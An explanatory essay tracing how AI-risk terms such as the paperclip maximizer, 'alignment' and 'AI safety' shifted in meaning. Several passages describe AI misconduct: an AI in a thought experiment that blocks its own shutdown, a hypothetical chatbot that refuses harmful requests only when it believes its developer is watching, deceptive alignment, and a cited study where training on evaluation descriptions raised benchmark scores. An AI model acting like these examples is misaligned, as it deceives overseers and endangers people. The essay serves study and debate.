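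After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, sceptics used the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a different argument, to mean that chatbots understood nothing and could do nothing new. Altman joked on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers, which only makes sense as a reply to a claim about minds. Researchers responded with experiments. One group trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the board, which is more than one would expect from a system that only stitches sequences together. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year.

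As the phrase "stochastic parrots" spread, some of the argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was lost and some was distorted. Bender and her colleagues did write that language models lack meaning, so people who quoted them on that point were accurate. But the popular version left out their concerns about energy use, unexamined data and the people whom the models insult or misrepresent. It also added a prediction that such systems would never do much, which the paper had not made. That prediction has held up poorly as models have improved. The paper's warnings about data and energy use do not depend on it, but people who had learned the phrase as a slogan could easily suppose that the warnings had failed too.

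## The paperclip maximizer: a thought experiment that came to teach a different lesson

The paperclip maximizer, the best-known thought experiment from the early mailing lists, is about an AI that uses up the whole world to make as many paperclips as possible. Most people who have heard of it take it as a warning to be careful what we tell machines to do. Yudkowsky, who believes he invented it, says his point was instead that developers may fail to give a powerful AI the goal they intend, however carefully they describe it.

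### Who thought of it first

The earliest known paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians' list on 11 March 2003, and LessWrong users have since quoted it. He feared AIs that would have nothing except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to us only because of our moral make-up. He mentioned the paperclips in passing, without explaining them.

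Less than five months later, Bostrom presented his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, and put it on his website within days. He used making paperclips as his example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have. He cited Yudkowsky on other matters but credited nobody with the paperclip example. He must have written the paper some time before the conference, possibly before Yudkowsky's message.

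Yudkowsky told the writer and podcaster Sam Harris that as far as he knew the idea was his, but that it "could still be Bostrom" (*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, 2018, transcribed by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI). In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he had set the idea out more fully. Nobody seems to have found one. Yudkowsky therefore has the earliest surviving use, by a few months, but the two men knew each other's work, and either could have got the example from the other in conversation.

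### A badly specified goal and a badly learned one

Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering someone who thought people should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He sympathised with the feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake. He expected a superintelligence to end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose best outcome happened to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the system picks the actions it expects to score highest.

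Applied to present-day systems, the argument starts with a laboratory that wants an AI with some worthwhile goal, such as curing diseases, and trains it by rewarding behaviour that looks right. Several different goals could produce the same behaviour during training, and the system may learn one that nobody chose. If it later becomes powerful enough to reshape the world, it will look for the outcome that scores highest by that goal. If the goal gives one point for each object of a certain kind, the system can score most by making the objects as small as possible, so it fills space with tiny shapes. Paperclips, which nobody asked for, stand for anything that would be worthless even to a person with very broad ideas of what is valuable.

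Researchers have seen harmless examples of a badly learned goal. In one experiment, they trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

In the popular version, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can. It uses up the factory's steel, finds more, prevents anyone from switching it off, and eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. The AI has exactly the goal its owner gave it, but the owner forgot to say when it should stop and what it should leave alone.

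Researchers call the factory owner's mistake a failure of outer alignment and the laboratory's a failure of inner alignment. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates both with a man called John and his AI, Mary. In the first case, John asks Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She drains his bank account, opens factories and releases a bioweapon so that nobody can turn her off. A more careful request might have prevented this. In the second, Mary likes making paperclips because of some quirk of her design and training data, so rewording the request would not help. She makes mountains of paperclips whether John asks for ten paperclips or for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali.

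The two failures therefore need different remedies. Someone worried about badly specified goals will try to write better ones, or build systems that ask what people mean. Writing better goals is harder than it sounds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely sure it had succeeded, since it might have miscounted or misremembered, so it would always have some reason to gather more resources and check again. Someone worried about badly learned goals has to find out what training produces, by looking inside the system for signs of what it is pursuing and testing whether it behaves the same way when its circumstances change.

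Both versions depend on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky defended it to Harris with another thought experiment, in which a visitor from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would work out how to make an enormous number while still growing food and doing research. He argued that if we could pursue paperclips intelligently for the reward, a machine could pursue them just as intelligently for their own sake.

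Yudkowsky also helped found Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas. Its page *Paperclip maximizer* gives a formal definition, in which the AI's utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last an hour score 1,000 × 3,600, or 3.6 million. The AI always takes the action it expects to lead to the highest total. The definition covers how the AI pursues its goal but not how it got the goal, so it fits both the factory owner's mistake and the laboratory's.

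### Whether the popular version is a distortion

Yudkowsky complained to Harris that the story had become "a little bit distorted in being whispered on". He objected to the factory in the popular version because he said the first general AI will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, and the people there are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He compared the popular version to a Hollywood plot that only works if somebody is stupid.

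But much of the popular version comes from Bostrom. His 2003 paper imagined a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". A "mistake in designing" could cover either failure, but Bostrom also wrote that the designers would specify the system's original motivations, and he ended the passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for. The factories appear only at the end of that story. In *Superintelligence*, the AI manages production in a factory from the start, and somebody has given it the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. So the version that Yudkowsky blamed on careless retelling appears in the most widely read book on the subject.

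Less evidence survives for Yudkowsky's version. In his 2003 message, an AI is "manufacturing" paperclips, and he mentions neither molecular shapes nor training that went wrong. He was still talking about ordinary paperclips in 2016, when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument he rejected. As quoted in Caplan (2016), he wrote that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use to make paperclips. In both places Yudkowsky was arguing that an intelligent machine need not have good values, or that an indifferent one can still kill people. He did not say how the machine got its goal, and the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" came into use only around 2019.

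The popular version is a fairly faithful simplification of what Bostrom published. It is a distortion only if Yudkowsky's intention defines the thought experiment. He may well remember that intention correctly, but readers could hardly have learned it from these texts.

### How the factory version spread

Bostrom was one of the main people who spread the thought experiment. When *Superintelligence* came out, he explained it to a reporter for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), starting with an AI that someone gives "an explicit goal", such as maximising the number of paperclips, and adding that the goal could be anything. At a talk in Santa Fe, which the NZ Herald reported, he described a superintelligence whose only goal was paperclips and a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe", without mentioning an instruction.

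Journalists and other writers kept the single goal, the lack of malice and the destroyed world, but usually dropped any doubt about whether developers can choose an AI's goal. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reduces the cause to "bad programming". In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans took the example from Bostrom's book and described someone programming the AI to produce paperclips and switching it on. He thought such an apocalypse less likely than non-economists believe. By February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* stated that Bostrom had described an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips". In P2P Foundation's *Nick Bostrom on the Paper Clip Maximizer*, a paperclip manufacturer gives the command and the AI starts with the steel in the factory.

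In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. According to Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, several of the site's staff quickly became addicted. Players make and sell paperclips and buy upgrades that automate the work, until the game more or less plays itself. Later they use up the Earth and then the universe. The game gave the idea some of the trialability it had lacked, because players could feel how absorbing it is to raise a single number and how little they noticed what they destroyed to do it. But the goal comes with the game, so players have no reason to wonder where an AI's goal would come from. TechYes (2017) introduced the game with the question of what would happen if we "asked" a superintelligent AI to make paperclips. Yudkowsky called *Universal Paperclips*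 a lovely game but said it went against his main points.

Some people drew a third lesson from the game. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay for the digital-art organisation Rhizome, calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and faults Bostrom for ignoring the economic system that produced the race to build AI. In this reading, the paperclip maximizer resembles a company that must always grow. The essayist knew Bostrom's version and deliberately repurposed it to argue against capitalism.

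Yudkowsky told Harris that people who greatly respect intelligence wonder why anything so clever would bother with paperclips. Others, who think of a computer as a lifeless thing that does what it is told, readily believe that it would make paperclips forever but doubt that it could become so powerful. The factory version, with its obedient machine, suits this second group because it fits what they already think about computers, which makes it more compatible in Rogers's terms. It also resembles old stories about genies and foolish wishes. A machine whose makers cannot tell what goals it has is less familiar and takes longer to explain.

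Repetition probably made the misunderstanding worse. A LessWrong user complained that people in the community always used paperclips when they could have used several different examples. Listeners could have worked out what several examples had in common, but those who heard only about paperclips tended to assume that paperclips, and therefore a factory, were important.

### The attempt to rename it

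LessWrong and its companion site for researchers, the Alignment Forum, share an encyclopedia. For years its entry on the paperclip maximizer credited Bostrom and referred to ordinary paperclips, as an archived copy shows (*Paperclip maximizer*, 2022). Editors had renamed the entry by 5 April 2023. In the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI wants to fill the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". A historical note explains that many people had thought the lesson was about a badly specified goal, when Yudkowsky had meant a badly learned one.

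The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* page shows that its editors also changed their minds about the thought experiment's origin. They first credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. They also softened the note, which at first gave the intended lesson as fact and later only as something Yudkowsky "has since stated". The later wording is more accurate, because little of his account appears in the early texts. But the editors didn't revise the whole page to match. Further down, the AI still makes paperclips and builds the manufacturing facilities from Bostrom's version.

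Some users disliked the change. One wrote on LessWrong that it might help to spread awareness of squiggles but that "epistemically this makes no sense". This user argued that an AI that maximizes real paperclips and one that maximizes worthless molecular shapes are different ideas, and that their shared origin is no reason to keep treating them as one. Another thought the paperclip story was a good way to teach beginners and asked where anybody had argued that an AI was more likely to maximize squiggles than anything else. In a later discussion, a defender of the squiggle version guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources to make tiny squiggles, and said that only the squiggles' worthlessness mattered, not their size. The first objection is stronger, because by 2023 the paperclip maximizer had meant a badly specified goal to most people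 for at least a decade, and the editors could have given the other idea its own entry.

The new name did not catch on even among LessWrong users. None of the posts listed on the site's page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* has "squiggle" in its title. Two of the posts, from 2025, are written to or about a "Paperclip Maximizer" that runs our world as a simulation.

### What people mean by it now

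Outside the community, the popular version is standard. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), an explainer from a training organisation for people who work with data, credits Bostrom, begins with an AI "given a single goal", and calls this the thought experiment behind AI alignment. Even specialists in computing use the popular version. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a professor of computer science at the University of Texas, describes it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. He then argues that a world devoted to making paperclips might be surprisingly rich, which drops Yudkowsky's assumption that paperclips stand for something worthless.

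The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025) uses the story differently, as part of the history of how Yudkowsky's circle alarmed Musk and Altman. According to a summary of the episode, his warnings reached the industry's leaders, but his advice not to build superintelligence yet was lost. They could have ignored that advice even if they understood the thought experiment correctly.

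Which lesson people draw from the thought experiment affects what they worry about. In a discussion among programmers in LWN's *Human extinction from alignment problems* (2023), one reader thought paperclip-style misalignment would matter less than people deliberately giving AI bad goals, and cited ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If the danger lies in what people ask AI to do, it makes sense to concentrate on those people. Another reader replied with a video about systems that learn the wrong goal, a problem that controls on users would not prevent.

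The popular version has also become less convincing. In 2017 TechYes explained that an AI with common sense might ask how many paperclips its owner wanted. Today's chatbots can do that, so someone who knows only the factory story could reasonably decide that the problem has gone away. Yudkowsky's version does not depend on a misunderstanding. He told Harris that a system could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips. A chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence against this, because a capable system with a different goal would also have reason to behave well while people could still correct it.

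## Alignment: from the goals of a future superintelligence to the behaviour of products

In 2014 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, began to call its central problem "alignment". It meant building a machine that is far more intelligent than people but still acts in ways that are good for humanity. AI companies now use the word for training chatbots to be helpful and to decline harmful requests, and other researchers apply it to fairness, human flourishing or the conduct of whole institutions. These senses differ enough that a chatbot can be aligned in one and dangerously misaligned in another.

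### From "Friendly AI" to "value alignment"

Before 2014 Yudkowsky spoke of "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined this as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He was thinking of systems that might go on to improve themselves far beyond the human level. The term referred to how an AI acts, whatever the mechanism behind it, and did not mean that engineers should copy human feelings of friendship. In one of his examples of failure, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers, exterminating humanity along the way. He expected at least 95 percent of people to agree that this was unfriendly.

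He already treated commercial products separately. He wrote that a company needed only as much Friendliness as its system's abilities required, and that it might not want data-mining software that argued with the chief executive about layoffs. He thought no commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, so the main aim was to build products that programmers could add stronger protections to later.

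A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) recalled that the name "Friendly AI" caused trouble because its technical meaning differed from its plain one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, complained that Bostrom's alternative, "the control problem", sounded as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. "Alignment" suggested pointing the rocket the right way as a normal part of building it.

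Nobody has established who first proposed the word "alignment". In a LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant from MIRI reported that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He remembered Stuart Russell, the textbook author, suggesting the term. Another participant asked Russell in person, and Russell said he had not coined it.

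Russell's own phrase was "value alignment". In 2014 he warned that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", as AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he explained that AI researchers worked on maximising a utility function and took the function as given. A machine could therefore be excellent at maximising its utility function and still make terrible decisions. He suggested that machines could learn what people want by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is desirable at that hour, without wanting any itself.

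In his Edge essay, Russell gave the possible end of the species as one reason for alignment research. Another, which he called "much more immediate", was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. Russell was one of the people who introduced the word "alignment", so it covered ordinary products almost from the start.

The word "values" also misled people. Critics asked what right scientists like Russell had to decide which values a machine should have. Russell replied in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he used the word as economists do, to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and that it would be better to speak of preferences. MIRI had dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

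### From good outcomes to the operator's wishes

Yudkowsky defined alignment as the study of how to develop very capable machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". In MIRI's December 2014 formal agenda, an aligned system was one that reliably pursued beneficial goals. The July 2016 agenda narrowed this to a system aligned with the interests of its operators. MIRI also began to illustrate the task with a deliberately trivial goal, getting an AI to produce two strawberries identical down to their cells without doing anything else disruptive. MIRI still cared about humanity, but it thought developers would have to learn how to give an AI any specific goal before they could give it a good one.

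Many technical researchers now start from a definition by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, and H prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Locking a hostile AI in a secure computer may prevent harm, but does not make the AI aligned. Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try, or what exactly a person wants.

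By 2021, when he was interviewed on the AXRP podcast, he was calling this "intent alignment". He had narrowed the definition but was still interested in the original danger, and his example of failure was still an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Seven months after Christiano's post, Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The small shift from Christiano's wording, from motives to behaviour, matters in practice because a researcher can observe behaviour but only infer motives.

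### Training on human ratings

A language model first learns to continue text, and a good continuation of a question may be another question. To turn the model into an assistant, developers show people two of its answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores each answer. In the usual formula, if answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). This gives 73 percent for a one-point lead and 88 percent for a two-point lead. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

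Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their own training method had aligned their model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general.

Later researchers have often been less careful, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 91 percent did not say which group's values they meant. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated answers, and it was usually under a hundred.

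These figures should be discounted somewhat. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works on training with human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. Whether a paper defines values is also partly a matter of opinion, and their annotators agreed on it only about 75 percent of the time. But the papers were among the most cited of their kind, so the missing definitions are unlikely to be just the habit of a few careless writers.

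### One chatbot under five definitions

Suppose a chatbot politely refuses to tell a user how to grow a dangerous virus whenever it thinks its developer might read the conversation. If it were sure that nobody would read it, it would give the instructions.

| Sense of alignment | What it requires | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | The AI benefits people and does not harm them | Fails, provided it plans well enough for the term to apply |
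| Value alignment | The AI's goals match human preferences | Fails, because its goals permit helping to make the virus |
| Good outcomes | Running the AI turns out well | Fails, unless people can watch it all the time |
| Intent alignment | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants | Depends on who the operator is |
| Human ratings | People who see its answers approve of them | Passes |

Whether the chatbot is intent-aligned depends on who counts as its operator. If the operator is the company, which wants the chatbot to refuse everywhere, then the chatbot is misaligned, because it is trying to avoid getting caught rather than to do what the company wants. If the operator is the user, the chatbot is misaligned when it refuses and would be aligned when it secretly helps. A different chatbot might give out the same instructions because it mistook the request for a harmless school exercise.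 By Christiano's definition, it would still be aligned with the company, though nobody should want to release it.

Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for AI systems that try to hide long-term goals from people. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) connects this worry with the fear of AI takeover. Raters would approve of such a chatbot if they saw only conversations in which it behaved well. Collecting more ratings from more people would not help, because the bad behaviour would never be in the sample.

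There is some evidence that tests can overstate how safe a model is. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on descriptions of how developers run evaluations. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that training on information about tests can raise a model's score, but it does not show that the models had a hidden goal.

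### Why the word broadened

Commercial appeal was part of the reason, and at least one person anticipated this. Under a LessWrong post about Russell's 2014 text, *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a commenter advised MIRI to present its work to industry as "goal alignment", separate from any talk of the "fate of humanity". The commenter argued that a firm whose trading software rewrites itself would pay for proof that the software would still try to make a profit. The commenter called this "just a branding suggestion", and there is no sign that MIRI followed it.

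AI companies later had their own reasons to want something similar. A raw text predictor makes a poor product, and training it on ratings makes it easier to use and less likely to embarrass the company. Companies could therefore spend money on alignment in this sense without accepting any argument about superintelligence. They can also advertise the result. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claim that its training method makes them value-aligned, which nobody had independently evaluated.

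Companies can also measure this kind of alignment. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Alignment* that the share of harmful requests that models reject has risen from almost zero to more than 97 percent. A developer can track this figure and try to improve it by the next release. No comparable measure exists of whether a system more capable than its makers would keep pursuing the goals they intended.

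Other researchers then added their own concerns. Laukkonen and colleagues list help in making weapons and deceptive AI under safety alignment, but also stereotyping, breaches of privacy, fraud and false statements. This looks like what Haslam calls concept creep. The word "misalignment" has spread horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to milder ones, such as flattering the user.

Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, extends "alignment" from machines to organisations. He calls a system "technically aligned" if it faithfully does what its operator intends, and points out that such a system can still entrench inequality or weaken democracy. He wants "sociotechnical alignment" instead, which also covers the institution that uses the system and the society around it. His examples of where technical correctness falls short include credit scoring and Facebook's recommendation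 algorithms. By this standard, one chatbot's refusal is little evidence of alignment, because a regulator would also have to examine the company's business model.

Kitsik's point about collective attention helps to explain why people wanted their subject to count as alignment. The British government, for example, has put £15 million into an Alignment Project. Researchers who study discrimination or democratic control are more likely to get such funding, and the attention that comes with it, if their work is called alignment.

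### The charge of strategy

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give the harshest account of this change in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings. They argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from using words such as "reasoning", "agent" and "hallucination", which suggest a human mind to the public but have much narrower technical definitions. When someone objects to the humanlike meaning, the researchers and companies reply that they meant the technical one. The paper's term for this practice is "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

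LaCroix and colleagues argue that the word "alignment" suggests to the public a moral harmony between AI and human values. In technical work it usually means a narrow proxy, such as a high score from a reward model. Developers can therefore seem to offer ethical assurance while committing only to a particular training method or benchmark. LaCroix and colleagues add that programmers would once have called a system faulty if it did something unintended, and they suggest "software bug" or "design defect" as a plainer name for misalignment. Those terms obscure a difference, because a programmer can often find the line of code that causes a bug, whereas a trained model has no such line to correct.

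There is good evidence that the two meanings exist, including the counts by Smart and colleagues. The evidence that speakers use them strategically is much weaker. LaCroix and colleagues argue from examples and did not measure how speakers use the word with different audiences. They quote Google's description of its products when discussing "agent", but they quote no company on "alignment" and describe no case of a company making the moral promise and then withdrawing it when questioned.

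They cite Russell's work among their sources for the popular meaning. But Russell told the public that he meant preferences, including preferences about pizza, and recommended giving up the word "values", which had caused the confusion. That would be an odd recommendation from someone who hoped to benefit from the confusion, even if one could call it a retreat to a technical definition.

LaCroix and colleagues first say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to communicate distinct senses of a word. Later they say that it needs no intention to deceive, and that a word can work strategically even when the speaker sincerely means only one thing by it, as long as people could have foreseen the misleading effects and institutions reward them. The charge is plausible under the looser definition, because the European Parliament's purchase shows that a claim of alignment can win customers.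 But many readers will take "strategic" to mean deliberate, so the title suggests a stronger accusation than the argument supports.

Some choices in the word's history were deliberate, but they mostly went in the other direction. MIRI gave up "Friendly", a warmer word than "aligned", and then left out "value" to prevent a misunderstanding. "Broadening" therefore describes what happened better than "repurposing", at least until someone finds a document showing that a company weighed the two meanings against each other.

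### Does the broader sense help or harm?

People who worry about the broadening of "alignment" say it makes an unsolved problem look solved. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "Aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, from "Goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work is on Aimability, but people now merge the two and may then assume that an obedient AI is a good one. MIRI adopted the word for the problem of preventing an AI takeover, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* treats that problem as one conception of alignment among several, and as "quite different" from the others.

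The confusion can affect how people understand policy. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI now argues that the world should stop developing AI until someone has solved the alignment problem. Someone who knows the word only from chatbots could reasonably reply that models already reject 97 percent of harmful requests, so the problem must be nearly solved. Both would be using the word correctly, but MIRI would mean the goals of a future superintelligence and the other person would mean the behaviour of current products.

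Those who defend a broader sense of alignment say that preventing disasters is too small an ambition. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare alignment research to psychology before it began to study happiness as well as illness. A chatbot can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. The researchers want developers to aim for human flourishing but let users and communities decide what that means, because it would be paternalistic for a company to decide for them. They also suggest that a model with good aims might avoid many harms without a separate rule for each, but they don't claim to have shown this.

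Großmann agrees that alignment in the narrow sense is not enough. Well-behaved AI systems can do damage together, for instance through competition, much as sensible individual decisions can add up to a traffic jam. But he does not want "misalignment" to cover every bad result. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its users wished. If transformers later severely harmed society, a definition based on consequences would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, though nobody at the time could have found anything wrong with it. Such a definition cannot help anyone test a system beforehand. He would keep alignment as one form of risk control and leave the rest to politics and institutions.

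Großmann's position seems the most sensible of these. The defenders of the broader sense are right that an AI can serve its operator faithfully and harm everyone else, but that does not mean one word should cover both problems. Their complaint also applies more to the operator-centred definitions of 2016 and 2018 than to the earliest ones. Friendly AI was supposed to benefit humanity, and Russell thought value alignment would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector". Some of the apparent broadening is a return to questions that technical researchers had set aside to make the problem manageable.

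Specialists can avoid most of the confusion by adding a word, as in "intent alignment" or "sociotechnical alignment", but they do not always do so. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments or companies could misuse alignment methods, for example to make a model refuse political questions, but it opposes halting the research. It cites suicides that it attributes to missing or faulty alignment in chatbots, then argues that artificial general intelligence would make secure alignment "absolutely critical". Within one paragraph, it uses "alignment" for both product safeguards and the control of a very powerful machine. This reasoning holds only if the methods that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice would also work on a system that can tell when people are watching it.

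## AI safety: a field's name adopted by governments, companies and critics

"AI safety" originally meant preventing a catastrophe caused by machines more capable than people. It now also covers fraud, discrimination, child protection and, in one international report, copyright. Governments used the term in the names of a summit and several new institutes in 2023, but by mid-2025 Britain and the United States had both removed it from the names of their institutes.

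### From catastrophe to an umbrella term

The phrase "AI safety" is plain enough that several people may have come up with it separately. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy often gets the credit, and he presented a paper on "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in 2011. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the field to worries in the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Safety then meant protecting humanity from harm caused by a powerful system's own flaws, and it had little to do with criminals or hackers.

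The 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied the term "AI safety" to accidents in ordinary machine learning and treated protection against attackers as a separate field. That boundary had largely disappeared by January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, which had 96 contributing experts, defined safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". According to Dobbe's summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the report covered malicious uses such as cyberattacks, malfunctions such as bias and loss of control, and "systemic" risks ranging from unemployment to environmental damage and copyright infringement.

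Haslam's theory of concept creep predicts this kind of widening for words about harm, but "safety" was also already in use for related work. Internet companies had long called their content-moderation departments "trust and safety", and "child safety" was an everyday phrase. When AI companies began to sell chatbots to the public, they needed people to do that work too. Training a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions is also technically much like training it to refuse a request for sexual images of children. Calling all of this safety was convenient, so the meaning could change without anyone intending it.

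### What engineers already meant by safety

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries had a technical meaning for "safety" long before AI researchers used the word. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that a safe system does not harm the people, nature or property around it. Engineers list the hazards, or conditions that could lead to harm, then rate each one by how severe and how likely the harm would be.

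Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety because doing what people want is a system requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car making a turn has to get into the correct lane, which is a system requirement. A safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could do what its passenger wants and still break this rule. She argues that AI developers have neglected safety by assuming that a system which does what they intended will do no harm.

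Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, follows the American engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and legal setting. A model that suggests drug doses may be safe in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each dose but dangerous in one where nobody does, even if it makes the same number of errors in both. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, partly because nobody can list the hazards of a system that people may use for anything. But he uses "safety" broadly himself, to include safeguarding democratic institutions and life on the planet.

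The older methods are hard to apply to the original worry about superintelligence. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of past failures, but there are no records of superintelligent systems escaping control. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and assess its risks within them. This would help with a medical chatbot, but much less with a system that could act outside those conditions on its own.

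Engineers also distinguish safety from security, but they define the terms differently. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. Lin and colleagues use safety for accidents and security for deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a number computed from the message that reveals accidental corruption. An eavesdropper could alter the message and compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate tampering.

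These definitions can conflict. If a terrorist tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, Lin and colleagues would count the trick as a security failure because it was a deliberate attack. By Khlaaf's definition, the result is a safety failure because the system helped to harm people outside it. Governments often use "security" to mean national security, which covers serious threats to a country whether or not anybody has attacked a computer.

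### The words on OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) measured how often OpenAI used "safety" and related words in public between December 2015 and July 2025 in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website and compared them with 180 papers and reports that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote. They also closely read the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag, and 30 publications that mentioned ethics. Their software counted 75 terms by year, treating variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one term. The counts below are for the website articles.

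| Term | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a five-fold rise in mentions of safety in 2023 and 2024, but they counted six times as many mentions in 2023 as in 2022, and nearly eleven times as many in 2024. These are raw counts, and a rate per thousand words would have shown how much of the rise, if any, came from companies publishing more text. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because mentions of alignment fell in 2023 while mentions of safety rose steeply.

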